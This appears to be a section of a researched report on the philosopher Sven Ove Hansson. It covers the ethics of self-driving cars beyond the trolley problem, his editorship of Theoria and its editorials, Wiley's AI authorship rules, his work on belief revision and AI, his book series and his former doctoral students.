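*Self-Driving Vehicles* gives much less weight to the question that made the subject famous, which is whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. The question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The paper opens by criticising an "extremely narrow" focus on such improbable dilemmas. Holstein, Dodig Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) took a similar view, and put "Beyond the Trolley Problem" in the subtitle of *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*.

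Nyholm (2018) defended the ethics of crashes as a very important topic because incidents in 2016 and 2018 had shown that self-driving cars do crash. But not every crash involves a dilemma. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The situation did not involve a choice between victims.

Antti Kauppinen's 2020 argument is harder to dismiss. He argued that people who choose to use a self-driving car take on some liability for the danger it creates, so designers should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to passengers. Hansson and his co-authors are right that dramatic dilemmas are rare, but the question of how to distribute risk comes up all the time. Whenever a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, for example, its distance from each affects who is in more danger. The difference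 on one trip is tiny, but over millions of trips it will change who gets hurt.

Later work still discusses the trolley problem but gives it less space. *Moral dilemmas of self-driving cars*, an overview chapter, covers levels of automation, safety precautions and the risks that the cars create before it discusses the trolley problem. In 2022 William Ratoff wrote in *Philosophy & Technology* about the right to drive, which will matter more if driverless cars become much safer than human drivers.

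In the 2021 overview, Hansson and his co-authors warn that terrorists could use self-driving vehicles to carry bombs. Terrorists can already do that with an ordinary van, so by Hansson's own second symmetry test the mere possibility is no argument against driverless cars. A more specific worry remains, that an attacker would no longer need to be in the vehicle.

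## What has Hansson done as an editor, and how much of it concerns AI?

Hansson has edited the general philosophy journal *Theoria* for 27 years, along with two book series and several special issues. Very little of this work is about AI. His editorials in the journal are mostly about philosophy as a profession. His editorial work closest to AI is on belief revision, the logic of changing one's mind.

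### Theoria

*Theoria* has appeared in yearly volumes since 1935. In 2016 Hansson called it Sweden's only international peer-reviewed philosophy journal. He took over as editor-in-chief in September 1999 from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had held the post since 1996. Rabinowicz stayed on, and in *CV Rabinowicz July 2021* (2021) he still listed himself as one of the journal's editors. KTH's *Theoria* (2026) names Hansson and Henrik Lundvall as the editors, so Hansson probably no longer makes all the decisions himself.

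Since Hansson arrived, the journal has grown from three issues a year in 2000 to four in 2005 and six by 2022. The June 2026 issue was the second of two on Saul Kripke, an American philosopher of logic and language.

### About a hundred editorials

Hansson's *List of Publications in English* (2016) includes 87 pieces he wrote as editor-in-chief of *Theoria*. Four later lists add at least 42 more: Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), PhilPeople, PhilArchive's *Theoria* and KTH's *Senaste publikationerna från Avdelningen för filosofi*. Of these 129 pieces, 22 are lists of Swedish doctoral theses in philosophy or an index to them, and a few are prize notices and the like. The other 100 or so are editorials, most of them two to five pages long.

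Many of them are about how philosophers should publish and judge each other's work:

| Subject | Editorials |
|---|---|
| Peer review | "Peer review in philosophy" (2002), "Ten commandments for journal referees" (2013), "What Can We Demand of a Referee Report?" (2020), "Philosophy without peer review?" (2023) |
| Plagiarism | "Philosophical Plagiarism" (2008), "Philosophical Plagiarism under the Spotlight" (2019), "Disguised Plagiarism" (2020), "Plagiarize or Perish?" (2021), "How not to deal with plagiarism" (2023) |
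| Authorship | "Who can write my dissertation for me?" (2015), "Who Should be Author?" (2017) |
| Publishing | "Information Technology and the Organization of Philosophical Research" (2011), "Predatory open access" (2014), "Citation of retracted papers" (2023) |

"Predatory" journals charge authors a fee and print their papers with little or no real review. In 2011 Hansson also joined nine other scholars in a 13-page round table on philosophy publishing. They included Hans Rott, who like Hansson works on belief revision, and Anthonie Meijers, a philosopher of technology.

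Other editorials are about philosophical method or the place of universities in public life. In 2025 Hansson published "The Demolition of American Science" and "Academic Freedom and Free Speech". His four editorials from 2026 are "To Define or Not to Define…", "New Words or Redefined Old Ones?", "Sham Advocacy or Serious Philosophy?" and "The Limits of Philosophical Charity".

None of the 129 titles mentions AI, and only the one from 2011 includes the word "technology". The lists have gaps, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and an editorial can discuss AI without naming it in the title, so some of his editorials may discuss it. But Hansson has clearly not used them to comment on AI laws while governments are writing them, which Floridi has done in some of his editor letters.

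### Submissions written with AI

Several of Hansson's regular subjects, including plagiarism, have become harder since chatbots became able to write academic prose. Copying a colleague's paragraph without credit wrongs the colleague and misleads readers about who did the work. Copying from a chatbot misleads readers in the same way, but there may be no colleague to credit. A journal that forbids only the theft of other people's words therefore needs another rule for AI.

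*Theoria* is published by Wiley, according to MPDL's *Theoria*, a record from the Max Planck Digital Library, and probably follows Wiley's rules. Under *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025), authors may use AI to assist their writing but not to replace it. They are fully responsible for the accuracy of the text and must check that its claims, citations and analyses fit their own expertise and research. They must also read the AI provider's terms of use. Terms that gave the provider ownership of the text, or limited what others could do with it, might prevent Wiley from publishing it.

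The rule on responsibility is clear, and it fits Rodrigues's view of the author as a curator. The line between using a chatbot as a companion and using it as a replacement is harder to draw, especially in philosophy. A toxicologist who lets a chatbot write up her results has still done the experiment. In a philosophy paper the argument is most of the work, so an author who asks a chatbot to come up with an objection and a reply and to draft both may have little left to do except check them. An editor can check the paper's citations but can rarely tell whether the author or the chatbot thought of the objection.

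### What Theoria prints

AI is also absent from the titles of the 50 *Theoria* items listed on PhilArchive, nearly all of which are from 2024. Several are about historical figures such as Leibniz and Bentham. One issue contains papers from a symposium for the logicians Dag Prawitz and Per Martin-Löf, who shared the Rolf Schock Prize in Logic and Philosophy in 2020. Martin-Löf's theory of types influenced several of the programs that now check mathematical proofs, but the symposium papers are about what makes an inference valid.

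At least one author, W. J. T. Mollema, has written about AI for *Philosophy & Technology* and about conceptual change for Hansson's journal, *Theoria*. The first piece was a commentary on Rodrigues's account of authorship. In the second, Mollema thinks Queloz and Cueni's theory only partly explains how concepts change, because it puts too much weight on change that starts from criticism.

A year's contents are weak evidence of an editor's preferences, since an editor can only publish what people submit. Philosophers with a paper on AI can send it to specialist journals and may never consider *Theoria*.

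### Belief revision and AI

Hansson edited work with a real connection to AI before he took over *Theoria*. In 1997 he wrote "What's New Isn't Always Best", the introduction to a special issue of the journal on belief revision, the subject of his first doctoral thesis. He wrote a similar editorial for the *Journal of Logic, Language and Information* in 1998. In 2011 he and Eduardo Fermé introduced an issue of the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* on 25 years of the field's standard theory.

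That theory is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It treats a person's or a computer's beliefs as a set of sentences and everything that follows from them. When a new sentence contradicts the set, AGM revision always accepts the new sentence and gives up enough old ones to restore consistency. PhilPeople's summary of a book by Fermé and Hansson describes the system as having "total trust in the input information".

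Suppose an office computer stores two sentences: Anna is on leave, and nobody on leave enters the building. The door system then reports that Anna came in at nine. AGM revision requires the computer to accept the report and remove one of the two stored sentences. But if a colleague borrowed Anna's card, the report is false and the computer should have kept both sentences.

The 1997 special issue was about "non-prioritized" revision, in which new information is not automatically accepted. Hansson later developed one version of it, called "credibility-limited revision", with Fermé and two others. The system has a set of sentences it could accept. If a new sentence belongs to that set, the system revises its beliefs in the ordinary way. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. This would let the office computer reject the door report, but only if someone had already decided which reports are credible,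 and the logic doesn't specify how to decide that.

Belief revision grew out of philosophy and computer science in the 1980s, and Hansson wrote for readers in both fields. He lists a 1993 paper, "Bridging a Gap Between AI Research and Philosophy", from a Scandinavian AI conference, and four articles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* between 1996 and 2016. He also wrote the entry on artificial intelligence for a Penguin dictionary of philosophy in 2005.

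This AI was mostly of an older kind, which stored its knowledge as explicit sentences or rules. Today's language models don't store knowledge this way, so nobody can apply AGM or its rivals to them directly. But they face the same problem. For example, a chatbot that searches the web may find a page that contradicts what it learned in training. If it always accepts the page, anyone who can publish a page can mislead it, but if it never does, it can't learn that anything has changed.

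### The book series

One of Hansson's two book series is also mainly about logic. He has edited *Outstanding Contributions to Logic* since February 2013, and each volume covers the work of one logician. He himself edited the 2014 volume on Makinson, one of the three founders of AGM, and wrote one of its chapters with Gärdenfors, another founder. The volume on Krister Segerberg includes a chapter by Hansson on operations of belief change.

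The series *Philosophy, Technology and Society* is more likely to include books on AI. It includes Hansson's anthology *The Ethics of Technology*, but how much it has published on AI is less clear. Sven Nyholm, who defended the ethics of crashes, published *Humans and Robots* with Rowman and Littlefield International in 2020. The book discusses who is responsible when robots cause harm and whether people can be friends with them. If it belongs to the series, Hansson's editorial work clearly extends to the ethics of AI, but having the same publisher does not prove that it belongs.

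Hansson has edited other books on technology, including *The Vision Zero Handbook* (2022), with Belin and two others, and *Technology and Equality* (2024), with Colleen Murphy.

### The case for philosophy of technology

Hansson published a five-page article in *Techné* in 2012 called "De-Marginalizing the Philosophy of Technology". He was then president of the society that runs the journal. As the title implies, he thought philosophers had treated technology as a marginal topic.

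His own books and articles suggest one remedy, to show philosophers in other fields that technology matters to their questions. He edited *The Role of Technology in Science* (2015) and wrote a chapter in it on what science learned from technological experiments. If people ran experiments to improve their tools and crops before there were scientists, philosophers of science can't fully explain the experimental method without looking at technology.

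In a chapter on computation, summarised on PhilPeople, Hansson similarly calls the study of algorithms and computability "a major contact point between mathematics, technology, and philosophy". The chapter covers the history of calculating devices, as well as attempts to express all reasoning as mathematics and to reduce all mathematics to the manipulation of symbols by simple rules. Those attempts are part of the background to AI as well as to computing. Hansson returned to the theme in "Technology and Mathematics", a 2020 article in *Philosophy & Technology*.

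Judging by the titles of his editorials in *Theoria*, Hansson seldom made this case there, although philosophers of every kind read the journal. It does publish some philosophy of technology, such as Tim Juvshik's 2023 article on whether artefacts depend only on their makers' intentions or also on society. But Hansson seems to have argued for the field mainly where people already cared about it. In 2025 he also wrote a one-page editorial for *TATuP*, a German journal of technology assessment.

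### Former students

Some of Hansson's former students write for *Philosophy & Technology* or advise it. By January 2016 he had supervised 25 completed doctorates, 20 in philosophy and the rest in fields such as toxicology and computer science. Fermé, who developed credibility-limited revision with Hansson, received his doctorate in computer science in 1999.

Two of the others, Martin Peterson and Per Sandin, appear earlier in this report. Peterson, who finished in 2003, co-wrote the comment on love letters by AI. In 2024, he and Barbro Fröding also published an article on privacy in "smart" cities. Sandin finished in 2005 and later joined Hansson on the journal's editorial board.

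Linda Johansson, who finished in 2013, worked on a subject closer to the governance of AI. In 2011, while a student, she published an article in *Philosophy & Technology* on whether it is right to use unmanned aircraft in war. Hansson's first three articles for the journal appeared in the same volume.

Elin Palm, who finished in 2007, helped Hansson develop an alternative to the kind of technology assessment he criticised. In "The Case for Ethical Technology Assessment" (2006), they proposed that ethicists follow a technology while engineers are still developing it, rather than try to predict its distant effects. They offered a checklist of nine areas where problems often arise, including privacy, power and how people make contact with each other. These three are now familiar topics in the ethics of AI, though the checklist was meant for new technology in general.

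Hansson's students have developed views of their own. In 2002 Peterson and Sandin joined him and two others in defending the precautionary principle, which roughly holds that people should act against a serious possible danger before science has proved it. Their article, "Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle", had 188 citations by February 2024, more than any other article on Exaly's list. But in 2006 Peterson published a paper arguing that the principle is incoherent as a rule for making decisions.
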